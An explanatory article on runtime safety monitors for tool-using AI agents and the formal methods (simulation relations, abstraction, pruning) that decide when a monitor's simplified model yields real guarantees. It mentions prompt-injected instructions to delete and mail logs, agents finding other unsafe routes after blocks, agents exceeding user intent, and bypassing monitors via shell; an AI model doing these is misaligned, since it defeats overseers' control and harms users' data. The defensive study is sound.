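# When a safety monitor's simplified world model can be trusted for agentic AI

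## What a safety monitor models and what it must leave out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It can run shell commands, edit files, send messages or release software, and some of these actions have irreversible effects. A safety monitor, also called a shield, gate or guardrail, examines each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it runs. Some monitors come with a guarantee, which may be a proof that the agent will never cause a specified harm or an upper bound on the probability that it will.

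Designers compute such a guarantee on a small model of the agent's environment. The real environment includes every file, credential, message and service within the agent's reach, and *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes it as generally too large to enumerate and only partly known. The model therefore treats many real situations as one and leaves out others. Whether the guarantee also holds for the running agent depends on what the model keeps.

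### The agent loop and the monitor's place in it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the language model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

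A monitor runs in the ordinary software between the model's request and its execution. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines a gate as a function of the effects so far, the proposed action and any scores from automated judges. The gate must allow the action, block it or substitute another before it takes effect. When the gate blocks an action, the language model typically receives an error and may then propose something else.

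The controller is whatever chooses the proposed actions. In principle the monitor can treat it as a black box. This is useful in practice because developers replace the language model every few months, and a safety argument about one model goes out of date with that model (Baheri and Wei, 2026, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*).

Monitors of this general kind are already in everyday use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. A second language model, the classifier, judges the tool calls that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade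 the classifier to approve a call, and removes tool outputs because they may carry an attacker's instructions.

Because of this omission, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. The classifier has no explicit transition model and comes with no proof, but its designers still had to decide what to leave out.

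### Checking one step at a time

The simplest monitors compare each action with a rule. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (a set of yes-or-no conditions) and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions hold). The paper's introductory rule, `@inspect_transfer`, is for an agent with access to financial tools. The trigger is a proposed transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. The user would therefore be asked to confirm a $100 transfer to a new colleague called Bob, but not one to their son Bob. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider.

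Rules like this work well where the harm is visible in the call itself. In a simulated household, an agent told to pour water onto a laptop plans to fill a mug, find the laptop and pour. An AgentSpec rule stops the pouring because the laptop is not on a list of things that may get wet. Such rules cut the share of hazardous instructions the agent carried out to zero in all ten categories, from 78.57% in the worst one. Completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

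The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks that appear in the test, so these figures are better evidence of what the language can express than of how well the rules catch hazards nobody foresaw. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, after seeing a tenth of the cases, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest.

When an action triggers the check, the check uses only the current state and the proposed action. It does not compute what may follow. This is enough for a bank transfer but not for many other tasks.

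Some calls are harmless in one state and damaging in another, so no list of forbidden calls can classify them. Anthropic gives the example of `git push`, which uploads code to a repository. A push to the team's private repository is routine, but a push to a public one may be a leak. The classifier now receives information about whether the destination is public or private. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved work, it also receives the repository's current status.

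Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier. Apollo then tested the revised classifier on attacks it had withheld. The revised version caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Added facts about the environment were the main change but not the only one, so the improvement can't be attributed to them alone.

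Harm can also come from a sequence of actions. In a file-system sandbox that Baheri and Wei built, deleting a file outside the protected directory does not count as harm by itself, but a deletion followed by a `send` does. A rule that remembers earlier actions could block the `send`. Their monitor looks ahead, so it can block the deletion. It did so when hidden instructions told an agent to delete the production logs and mail them out.

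Timing raises a similar problem. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with AgentSpec's, calls the earlier rules reactive. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A check that fires at the tenth minute is too late if the robot needs two minutes to get back.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that runtime monitors such as AgentSpec and ProbGuard give guarantees only for one step or a short horizon. It also describes settings in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because the models found other unsafe routes after an action was blocked.

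### States, actions and the abstraction map

A monitor needs a model of what actions can lead to. This model is usually a transition system, which consists of a set of states (one of them initial), a set of actions, and steps between states. A step from x to x′ under action u means that taking u in x can lead to x′. The same action may have several possible results, because tools fail and people refuse. An uncontrollable outcome is one that the monitor cannot prevent once it is under way, such as a tool's result or a human's decision. The concrete system is the transition system of the real environment in full detail.

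A safety property has the form "the system never reaches a bad state". Wang, Poskitt and colleagues write it in *ProbGuard* as **AG** ¬*unsafe*, where **A** ranges over all possible paths and **G** over all moments on a path. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps, when the system reaches the bad state, so a component that works step by step may be able to prevent it. "The agent eventually finishes its task" is not a safety property, because no finite record can refute it.

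The abstract model is a smaller transition system, and predicates are the usual way to build its states. A predicate is a yes-or-no fact about the concrete state, such as "a human has approved this file". Given predicates p₁, …, pₙ, the abstraction map α sends each concrete state x to its list of answers:

α(x) = (p₁(x), …, pₙ(x)).

A monitor that describes a system with n yes-or-no predicates has at most 2ⁿ abstract states, however large the system is. Baheri and Wei apply such predicates to an agent's entire transcript so far, including every prompt, call and reply. In their sandbox, the predicates record whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation and has already issued a destructive call. The monitor treats two transcripts with the same answers as the same state, whatever else differs between them.

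Engineers can choose only predicates that the monitor can evaluate at the time of the check. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this constraint in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The user's intentions and the applicable policies are available before the agent observes anything, the condition of its surroundings only after it has observed them, and the details of physical motion only while it moves. They conclude that no single guardrail can certify all of this. For example, a care robot's plan to visit Room 15 may satisfy every policy and still be wrong because a clinical procedure has closed the room. An agent that only edits files has no physical motion to check, but a policy check made before the disk is inspected still cannot account for what is on it.

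### A file-deletion example

Suppose an agent may delete a file only if a human approved that file. There are two files, A and B. The concrete state records which file has approval (none, A or B), which file the agent has selected (A or B), and whether a wrongful deletion has occurred (yes or no). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states.

The agent can select A, select B, or delete the selected file. The human can approve A or B, and a new approval replaces the old one. Deleting the approved file does not change this record, because the example does not track which files still exist and an approval remains valid after use. Deleting any other file permanently sets the third entry to yes. The safety property is that this entry never becomes yes.

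The monitor keeps two predicates, "something is approved" and "a wrongful deletion has occurred", so it has four abstract states. Each pair in the table lists the approved file first and the selected file second.

| Abstract state | Concrete states merged in it | What a deletion does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing approved, no wrongful deletion | (none, A), (none, B) | Wrongful in both |
| Something approved, no wrongful deletion | (A, A), (A, B), (B, A), (B, B) | Harmless in (A, A) and (B, B), wrongful in (A, B) and (B, A) |
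| Nothing approved, wrongful deletion | (none, A), (none, B) | The harm has already occurred |
| Something approved, wrongful deletion | (A, A), (A, B), (B, A), (B, B) | The harm has already occurred |

The problem is in the second row, which merges states where the same action has opposite consequences. The monitor has discarded the fact that distinguishes those states.

A deployed monitor can fail in much the same way. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which the coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's consent as covering an action it did not cover. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

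Gu and Zhu avoid the merger by attaching to each approval a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved object, so that approval of one object cannot authorize an action on another. This makes the model larger, because approvals of different objects now need separate entries. Baheri and Wei give the general rule that any call argument that affects the outcome must appear in either the action or the abstract state. In the example, even if "delete A" and "delete B" were separate actions, the monitor would still need to know which file has approval.

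### How a correct proof can fail to protect

Even if a designer correctly proves that the monitor is safe on the four-state model, the agent may still delete the wrong file.

The model may omit something that the system can do. If the designer assumes that a deletion after any approval is harmless, the model contains no step from the second row of the table to a wrongful deletion, although the concrete system can take one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a less obvious case involving junctions, which are folder entries that point to another folder. A model in which deleting a folder affects only what is stored beneath it has no step for deleting files through a junction. The designer may also omit a harm, for example by not listing a credential leak among the bad states, a case that Gu and Zhu discuss.

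The monitor may instead have the wrong record of the current state. Gu and Zhu describe one system whose initial record holds an approval that no human gave, and another in which an incident freezes all software releases but the monitor never receives that information. Even if every transition in the model is accurate, the decision is wrong because the monitor looks it up under the wrong state.

Finally, an action may bypass the monitor, for instance when an agent calls a deployment service directly from a shell. Rechecking the proof would not reveal any of these faults.

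### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a research programme that makes the world model an explicit part of the argument for safety. Each system has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI affects its environment; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want developers to present a positive safety case, with quantified evidence that the system is safe. They argue that testing alone does not provide this because testers can miss serious faults.

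The 2024 proposal requires a world model because, without one, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, whereas most harms are outcomes in the world. AgentSpec's rules are limited for the same reason. Whether "Delete B" is harmful, for example, depends on what B is and who approved its removal. Gu and Zhu's monitor fits the scheme on a small scale. Its world model is a workflow of approvals, budgets and tool calls, its specification is a set of forbidden states, and a proof about the computed monitor serves as the verifier. The 2024 proposal extends much further, to world models that are verified abstractions of the laws of physics.

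In reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved in the model should hold for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the bound weakens quickly over long tasks. With ε = 0.001 and 300 tool calls, it is about 0.74, which is poor assurance against an irreversible harm.

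They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but designers might still not have such a model in a form they could inspect. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others examine those assumptions.

Under the proposal, the model need not be complete, and the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people use the system. But the model must include every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it must also over-approximate, which means allowing everything the real system can do and possibly more. In the file example, a deletion in the second row of the table must therefore have two possible results in the model, one harmless and one wrongful. A monitor that has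 to exclude the wrongful result will refuse every such deletion, including those that a human approved.

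## Simulation relations: when a safety proof on a coarse model holds for the real system

A monitor that treats every deletion after an approval as dangerous gets in the way of safe deletions, while one that treats every such deletion as harmless can let an agent destroy files. Both monitors can use the same four abstract states and differ only in the steps between them, so a designer needs a way to check a model's steps against those of the real system.

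Computer scientists have used simulation relations since about 1970 to show that a safety proof on a coarse model holds for the real system. The designer pairs each concrete state of the system with an abstract state of the model that represents it, then checks that whenever the system can take a step, the model can take a matching one. If it always can, a proof that the model never reaches a bad state also holds for the system.

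### The conditions and the proof

Let R be a relation between concrete and abstract states, and write x R z when R pairs the concrete state x with the abstract state z. R is a simulation relation if it meets three conditions:

1. For every initial concrete state x there is an initial abstract state z with x R z.
2. If x R z and the action u can take the system from x to x′, then u can take the model from z to some z′ with x′ R z′.
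3. If x R z and x is a bad state, then z is a bad state too.

The theorem is that if such a relation exists and the model cannot reach a bad state, the system cannot reach one either.

To prove it, take any run of the system, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Condition 1 gives an initial abstract state z₀ with x₀ R z₀. Now suppose that after k steps the model can reach an abstract state zₖ with xₖ R zₖ. The system then takes some action and moves to xₖ₊₁. By condition 2, the model has a step under the same action from zₖ to some zₖ₊₁ with xₖ₊₁ R zₖ₊₁, so the model can reach zₖ₊₁ as well. By induction, R pairs every state on the run with an abstract state that the model can reach. If xₙ were bad, zₙ would be bad by condition 3, so the model could reach a bad state, which contradicts the safety proof on the model.

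*Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) uses a stronger third condition, which requires paired states to agree on every fact the specification mentions. The weaker condition is enough for a claim that something never happens.

Because condition 2 allows no exceptions, the conclusion is equally strong for runs of any length. By contrast, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ that Dalrymple and colleagues offer for an uncertain model shrinks with every tool call.

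The theorem still applies when a monitor removes steps from the system. Suppose R comes from an abstraction map α, so that x R z means α(x) = z, and the monitor permits an agent's action in state x only if the action is on a list for the abstract state α(x). Unlisted agent actions are then removed from both the system and the model. Any agent action left in the system is on the list for α(x), so the model still has the matching step. Human decisions stay in both because the monitor cannot refuse them. To show that the monitored system is safe, it is therefore enough to prove that the restricted model never reaches a bad state.

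This argument holds whether the language model proposing the actions is careful, confused or following an attacker's instructions, so the monitor can treat the model as a black box. The argument does assume that the monitor looks up the right abstract state.

### Milner's idea of checking one step at a time

The essay *where simulation came from* (2025) traces the idea to a handwritten 1970 memo by the British computer scientist Robin Milner. Milner noticed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form to save time or space, but still think in terms of the natural one. His example is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text, such as replacing each "o" in "foo" with "bar" to give "fbarbar". The real program works on arrays of characters, but the programmer has in mind an ideal, unwritten program that works on strings. Milner made the correspondence between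 the two explicit and showed that if the ideal program is correct, so is the real one.

Milner published the idea in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), where he also showed that simulation is a quasi-ordering, so simulations can be chained. If a detailed workflow model simulates the environment and a four-state model simulates the workflow model, then the four-state model simulates the environment. A designer can therefore simplify in stages and check each stage separately.

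Sources differ on which system simulates the other. In Milner's memo, the real program simulates the ideal one. In model checking, which automatically searches a finite model for violations of a specification, the abstract model simulates the concrete system.

The computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, quoted in *where simulation came from*, attributes the technique's strength to its local checks. The designer lists the pairs of states and tests the conditions on each pair, without following a whole run. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, relies on the same principle.

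Because the check is local, a model can fail it and still be sound. Suppose the model fixes the human's answer as soon as the agent requests approval, while the real human decides an hour later. Every real run has a counterpart in the model, so "never" claims carry over to the real system. But condition 2 fails, because whether R pairs the real waiting state with "will grant" or with "will refuse", one of the human's possible answers has no matching step in the model.

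Backward simulations, which Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) cover, can handle such cases by matching a run from its last step to its first. They are of little use to a monitor, because it could not determine its abstract state until the human had answered.

### Checking a hand-written model

The file-deletion example is small enough to check completely. Each of its five actions (two selections, two approvals and the deletion) has exactly one result in each of the 12 concrete states, so condition 2 covers 60 concrete steps. R pairs each concrete state with the abstract state that matches its values for the monitor's two predicates.

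Suppose the designer writes the model's steps by hand. Selecting a file does not change the abstract state, and an approval makes "something is approved" true. A deletion is harmless if something is approved and wrongful otherwise. In this model, a monitor that permits deletions only when something is approved is provably safe.

Conditions 1 and 3 hold. Condition 2 holds for all 24 selections, all 24 approvals and ten of the 12 deletions. It fails for the other two deletions. In one, A is approved and B is selected, so deleting takes the system to a wrongful deletion, but the model has no step from "something approved, no wrongful deletion" to "something approved, wrongful deletion". In the other, B is approved and A is selected, and the same abstract step is missing.

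The model thus matches 58 of the 60 steps, but the proof about the model does not reliably carry over to the system. For example, a run can start with A selected and nothing approved. The human approves A, the agent selects B, and the agent deletes. The model has matching steps for the first two but not for the third, so the induction fails there.

A coarse model that matches the real system on 97% of the steps does not guarantee safety 97% of the time, because a controller may choose one of the two remaining steps whenever it can. The fault might not show up in logs of ordinary work if the agent usually deletes the file it was given permission to delete.

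### Existential abstraction

A designer can avoid such omissions by deriving the model's steps from the system's steps. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, start from an abstraction map and give the model a step wherever some concrete state has one. With actions added, their rule is:

The model has a step from z to z′ under u exactly when there are concrete states x and x′ such that α(x) = z, α(x′) = z′, and u can take x to x′.

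Similarly, an abstract state is initial if any concrete state merged into it is initial, and bad if any of them is bad. This construction is called existential abstraction because one suitable concrete step is enough to justify an abstract step.

This rule automatically yields a simulation relation that pairs each system state x with α(x). If the system can step from x to x′, those two states satisfy the rule, so the model has a step from α(x) to α(x′). Clarke and colleagues call the resulting model the minimal abstraction. A designer can add steps to it and it stays sound, but removing any step breaks condition 2 for α.

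In the file example, existential abstraction adds one step to the hand-written model, so deleting a file when something is approved can now also lead to a wrongful deletion. The model is sound again, but a monitor that relies on it must block every deletion.

Some of the resulting alarms are false. If A is initially selected, the human approves it and the agent deletes immediately, the model allows a wrongful deletion that the real system does not. If the agent selects B between the approval and the deletion, the wrongful deletion is real. The model cannot distinguish these cases because selecting a file does not change the model's state. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* starts from existential abstraction and uses such false alarms to decide which details to restore.

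The minimal abstraction can also be hard to compute, because computing it requires a representation of the full system, which was too large to handle. Clarke and colleagues instead work from the program text. They write the program's steps as a logical formula, replace each basic operation in it with an abstract version, and combine the results.

This can add steps that the minimal abstraction lacks. For instance, "something approved" merges some states where A is the approved file with others where B is. If an action required both A and B to be the approved file, the combined model would allow it, although no concrete state meets both conditions. The models are still sound because the method never loses a step.

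The 1994 paper reports that the gain in scale was large enough to check a processor component with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. A smaller example, a 16-bit multiplier, shows how the saving arises. The model kept only the remainders of one factor and the result after division by a small number. The researchers repeated the check with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 as the divisor. Together, the five remainders determine any number below 110,880, which covers all 65,536 possible outputs. The whole check took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, while the same check on the full multiplier was impractical.

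The multiplier's specification allowed the circuit to report an overflow instead of an answer, so a circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. A second abstraction ruled this out by keeping only the rough size of each number, which is enough to show that small products do not cause an overflow. Safety monitors have the same problem, since a monitor that blocks everything satisfies any specification that lists only what must never happen.

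Clarke and colleagues had the complete program text. An agent's environment has no such text, so the condition "some concrete state has this step" covers services and people whose behaviour nobody has written down. A designer can compute the existential abstraction of a formally described workflow, but must separately argue that the workflow includes everything the environment can do.

### Abstract interpretation and the Galois connection

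Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed a more general account of sound approximation in the 1970s, for tools that analyse programs without running them. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, present it as a common framework for analyses that had seemed unrelated. It works with sets of concrete states. A function α turns a set S into an abstract description, and a function γ turns a description a into the set of all concrete states that fit it. The two functions form a Galois connection if, for every S and every a,

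α(S) ⊑ a exactly if S ⊆ γ(a),

where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as".

It follows that S ⊆ γ(α(S)), so translating a set into a description and back may add states but never loses any. In the file example, α turns the single state with A approved, A selected and no wrongful deletion into "something approved, no wrongful deletion", and γ turns that description back into four states.

Let post(S) be the set of states that the system can reach from S in one step, and let post♯ be the corresponding operation on descriptions. The abstract operation is sound if

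α(post(γ(a))) ⊑ post♯(a)

for every description a. If a covers the current state, post♯(a) then covers the next one, and the induction runs as before. When α comes from a map on single states, as it does with predicates, this inequality is condition 2 in another notation.

The more general form also allows overlapping descriptions, such as intervals of numbers. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, gives the example of a loop that counts from 1 to some large number m. The analysis finds the intervals [1, 1], [1, 2] and [1, 3]. Reaching m this way would take very long, so the analysis jumps to an interval whose upper end is the largest integer the machine can store. This interval is sound but imprecise, and further passes bring its upper end back down to m. A monitor could treat the number of messages sent or the amount of money spent in the same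 way.

Cousot recalls that he and Radhia Cousot wanted to prove such analyses correct against a formal definition of how a program executes, instead of assuming that they work. They had found errors in earlier papers, including a wrong rule for the signs of numbers. When they presented their own method at a conference, one listener kept looking for a case in which it would run forever. Peter Naur, who was chairing, stopped him by pointing out that there was a proof, so he could not find a counterexample.

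For an agent's monitor, that reply depends on how accurate the formal definition behind the proof is. The definition would have to describe the tools, services and people that the agent deals with, and any error in it could allow a counterexample.

### Which claims carry over

An over-approximation is a model that contains a counterpart of every run of the system, and perhaps other runs. A claim about all runs therefore carries over from the model to the system, but a claim that some run exists may not, because that run may exist only in the model.

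The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) classify properties by whether they concern all runs or some run, and by whether something always holds or eventually happens. The table applies this classification to agents. It assumes paired states agree on the fact p and every state has at least one next step.

| Claim | Example | If true of the model, true of the system? | If true of the system, true of the model? |
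|---|---|---|---|
| On every run, p always holds (**AG** p) | No wrongful deletion ever occurs | Yes | Not necessarily |
| On every run, p eventually holds (**AF** p) | The agent's temporary access always ends | Yes | Not necessarily |
| On some run, p eventually holds (**EF** p) | The agent can finish the release | Not necessarily | Yes |
| On some run, p always holds (**EG** p) | The agent can work without ever going online | Not necessarily | Yes |
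| From every reachable state, some run leads to p (**AG EF** p) | The agent can always still restore the backup | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

A claim that the agent can do something may hold in the abstract model but fail in the real system. In the file example, the existential abstraction lets the agent delete harmlessly whenever a file is approved, because one of the merged states has such a step. But the agent can't delete harmlessly from the concrete state where A is approved and B is selected.

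This limits what a designer can prove about a monitor's usefulness. "The agent can still finish its task" means that at least one run reaches the goal, so a proof on an over-approximation may rely on a run that the real system doesn't have. But if the model has no path to the goal under the monitor's restrictions, the real system has none either, and the monitor makes the task impossible.

"Eventually" claims carry over from the model to the system in principle, but merging states often makes them impossible to prove on the model. Suppose a tool stops after three failed attempts, and the model merges the three attempts into one state called "retrying". The model then contains a loop in which the tool retries forever, so the claim that the tool eventually stops is false on the model even though it is true of the system.

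An abstraction can also hide dead ends. If it merges a state in which the system is stuck with one in which it can proceed, the model shows a way forward for both. Clarke and colleagues note that a designer who wants to exclude dead ends must prove the stronger claim that the system makes progress. According to a footnote, one of the three thinks this is the better goal anyway, since he "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might".

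A model needs a second, stricter set of steps to prove "can" claims. It has a guaranteed step from z to z′ under u only if u can take every concrete state merged in z to some state merged in z′. A path of guaranteed steps starting at z has a matching path in the real system from every concrete state merged in z. In the file example, approving A is a guaranteed step from "nothing approved" to "something approved". Deleting after an approval gives no guaranteed step, because the result depends on which file is selected.

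*The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) shows that even the richer abstraction frameworks of the time were incomplete for claims that some run has a property and for mixed claims like the one in the last row of the table. It remedies this by letting a model split an abstract state into more precise ones during the proof.

### Bisimulation preserves claims in both directions

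A bisimulation is a simulation relation that also holds in reverse. If x R z and the model can step from z to z′, the system must be able to step from x to some x′ with x′ R z′. The condition on initial states also applies in both directions, and paired states must agree on every fact in the specification. Grumberg states the theorem that two bisimilar systems satisfy exactly the same formulas of CTL*, a logic that can express every row of the table.

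Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. For example, in one ticket system for approvals, a request waits in a queue and may receive approval at any time. A second system has the same queue but can also lose a request, which then waits forever. The second simulates the first because it can do everything the first can. The first also simulates the second, because a request in its queue may wait forever too. Yet the claim "a pending request can always still receive approval" is true only of the first. The systems are not bisimilar because a lost request has no step to match an approval in the first system.

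Bisimulation allows little simplification. Suppose the only thing that matters in the file example is whether a wrongful deletion has occurred. The six concrete states after a wrongful deletion can then merge into one, because no later action undoes the harm. The other six must all stay separate. For example, the state where A is approved and selected can't merge with the state where B is approved and selected. An immediate deletion is harmless in both, but if the agent selects A before deleting, the deletion is harmless only where A is approved. The smallest bisimilar model therefore has seven states instead of 12.

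Clarke and colleagues also found that requiring what they call exact approximations, which meet a still stricter condition, generally allows very little simplification. A designer who needs only a "never" guarantee can use simulation in one direction and merge far more states, but the monitor will then block some harmless actions.

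## Pruning: which parts of the environment can be dropped

Existential abstraction merges states but keeps a counterpart of every step the system can take. A designer can also shrink a model by deleting parts, such as a variable, an action, one of an action's possible results, or one of the orders in which two steps can occur. Some deletions provably leave the answer to a safety question unchanged. Others turn the model into an under-approximation, which omits some of the real system's behavior, and a proof on that model doesn't cover the omitted behavior.

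### Variables that cannot affect the property

Cone-of-influence reduction removes variables that have no effect on the property. Kofroň, in *Abstractions and Symmetries*, defines it for a system in which each variable vᵢ gets its next value from a function fᵢ of the current values. The cone C is the smallest set of variables that meets two conditions:

- C contains every variable that the specification mentions.
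- If C contains vₖ, and fₖ depends on vⱼ, then C contains vⱼ.

The designer deletes every variable outside the cone C, which merges states that differ only in those variables. Nothing in the cone depends on the deleted variables, so the merged states behave alike. The full and reduced models are therefore bisimilar, and claims about what can happen and claims about what never happens both carry over.

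In the file example, whether a deletion is wrongful depends on which file has approval and which file the agent has selected. Both variables are in the cone, so all 12 states remain. If the model also had a variable for the agent's display language, the reduction would remove it. The four-state monitor goes wrong because its designer dropped the identities of the approved and selected files, which are in the cone.

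Program slicing applies the same idea to source code. It starts from the statements that matter for the property and works backwards to everything that can influence them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Slicing for Model Reduction of Concurrent Object-Oriented Programs* (Dwyer, Hatcliff and colleagues, 2006) lists the dependences that a slicer must follow. A statement may use a value that another statement sets, or run only if a condition holds. In programs with several threads (parts that run concurrently), it may also read a value that another thread writes, or wait for another thread to release a lock.

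In tests on ten Java programs, slicing almost always saved time and memory, with little overhead. It helps less with hand-written design models, because the people who write them have already left out most of the irrelevant detail. A designer who models an agent's workflow by hand also leaves out detail this way, without a slicer to check the omissions.

One missed dependence is enough to break either method. Dwyer and colleagues discuss aliasing, in which two names refer to the same object, so a change made through one also affects the other. Windows junctions create aliases for folders. Suppose A is a junction to the folder that holds B, and the designer's rule for deletions doesn't cover junctions. Then the variable recording where A points falls outside the cone. In the reduced model, deleting A after a human has approved the deletion is harmless, but the real command may also delete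 B. The cone theorem guarantees only that the reduced model agrees with the rules the designer wrote.

### Redundant orders of independent steps

Partial-order reduction leaves out orders of events. Ten tool calls that don't affect one another can occur in more than 3.6 million orders. Together these orders pass through 1,024 states, but they all end in the same state. Checking a single order, with 11 states, may be enough.

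Two steps are independent if neither disables the other and both orders lead to the same state. In each state, the search follows only a subset of the possible steps, known as an ample set. Kofroň gives four conditions for choosing it:

1. The ample set is empty only if no step is possible.
2. On every path from the current state, a step that depends on a member of the ample set can't occur until some member of the set has occurred.
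3. If the set leaves out any possible step, its members don't change any fact that the specification mentions.
4. The search can't go round a cycle that postpones a possible step forever.

If all four hold, a "never" claim is true of the reduced graph exactly if it is true of the full one.

The second condition is easy to overlook because it concerns steps that aren't yet possible. Suppose the monitor permits deletions only once the human has approved something. Nothing is approved yet, and B is selected. The human may approve A, and the agent may select A. These two steps are independent, since either order ends with A approved and selected. A search that always takes the selection first finds only the harmless deletion of A. It misses the state in which A is approved but B is still selected, where the agent can wrongly delete B. *Local State Space Analysis to Assist Partial Order Reduction*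 (2020) gives the same reason for looking beyond the steps that are currently possible.

The fourth condition prevents what *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (2015) calls the ignoring problem. For example, an agent that repeatedly checks a build's status returns to the same state each time. If the search always chooses that check, it never examines a deletion by another process.

Specialists have also made mistakes here. *What's wrong with on-the-fly partial order reduction* (Siegel, 2019) showed that a standard algorithm for combining this reduction with another optimisation was incorrect. The algorithm had been published more than twenty years earlier, and popular model checkers were using it.

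Even a correct reduction is suitable only for checking a monitor, not for building its table of permitted actions, because the real system may take the steps in an order that the search skipped. The table would then have no entry for the states in between.

### A clean-up job missing from the model

Suppose the agent in the file example can also move the selected file into a temporary folder, which is empty at the start. A scheduled job empties that folder every night, whether or not a human approved the files in it. The designer leaves the job out of the model because the agent can't start it.

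The concrete state now also records whether each file is in the temporary folder, which makes 48 states. Because the designer left the job out of the model, nothing in it depends on these two entries. Cone-of-influence reduction removes them and returns the original 12 states, in which moving a file has no effect. A monitor that permits every move but only allows the approved file to be deleted is provably safe on this model. In the real system, the agent moves B to the temporary folder without approval, and the job deletes it that night. The reduction was correct for the model, but it removed the files' locations only because the job was missing.

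Once the designer restores the job to the model, the model includes the path to harm. Permitting moves only for the approved file doesn't prevent the harm. The human may approve A, the agent may move A, and the human may then approve B before the job runs. The new approval replaces the old one, so the job deletes A without approval. The monitor can't block the human's decision or the job, so it must refuse every move.

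A clean-up process contributed to a large outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several software workers that install plans for directing traffic to DynamoDB, a database service. Each worker checks once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the one in use. Long delays left one worker's check out of date. A second worker installed a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first worker then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that plan while it was in use. This removed all of the service's network addresses in the region.

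*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reconstructs the failure in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and steps. An early version of the model treated each worker's whole run as one uninterrupted step, so the failure could not occur. The failure appeared after the author split the run into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The single-step version had left out some of the possible orders of events. Partial-order reduction does this too, but only for independent events, and these were not independent. A monitor's designer makes the same mistake by modelling "check the approval, then delete" as one step when the approval can change in between.

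There is also reason to keep unlikely events in the model, such as a command that times out after it has already taken effect. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes a flaw in an early DynamoDB design that could lose data. The flaw had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing before a model checker found it, and the shortest run that exposed it had 35 steps. The article argues that such a flaw can't be dismissed as improbable, because AWS engineers had seen combinations of events at least as complicated in practice. The engineers therefore include failures, repairs and the actions of human operators in their models.

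### Blocked actions and omitted outcomes

A designer can safely leave an action out of the model if the monitor blocks it, because blocking removes it from the real system too. Leaving out an outcome that the monitor can't prevent is unsafe.

For a simulation relation, the model therefore has to match a real step only if the step starts from a state the monitored system can reach and the monitor either permits the step or cannot refuse it.

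| Left out of the model | What the monitor does or can do | Does a "never" proof still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment tool the agent rarely needs | Blocks every call to it | Yes |
| The same tool | Permits calls to it | Not necessarily |
| A permitted command that times out after taking effect | Cannot choose the result | Not necessarily |
| Another user's edit to a shared file | Cannot refuse it | Not necessarily |

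The first row assumes that the agent has no other route to the tool, such as a shell command.

A limit on run length works the same way. If a proof covers only the first 50 steps, the monitor can stop the agent before step 51, but a scheduled job may still run afterwards.

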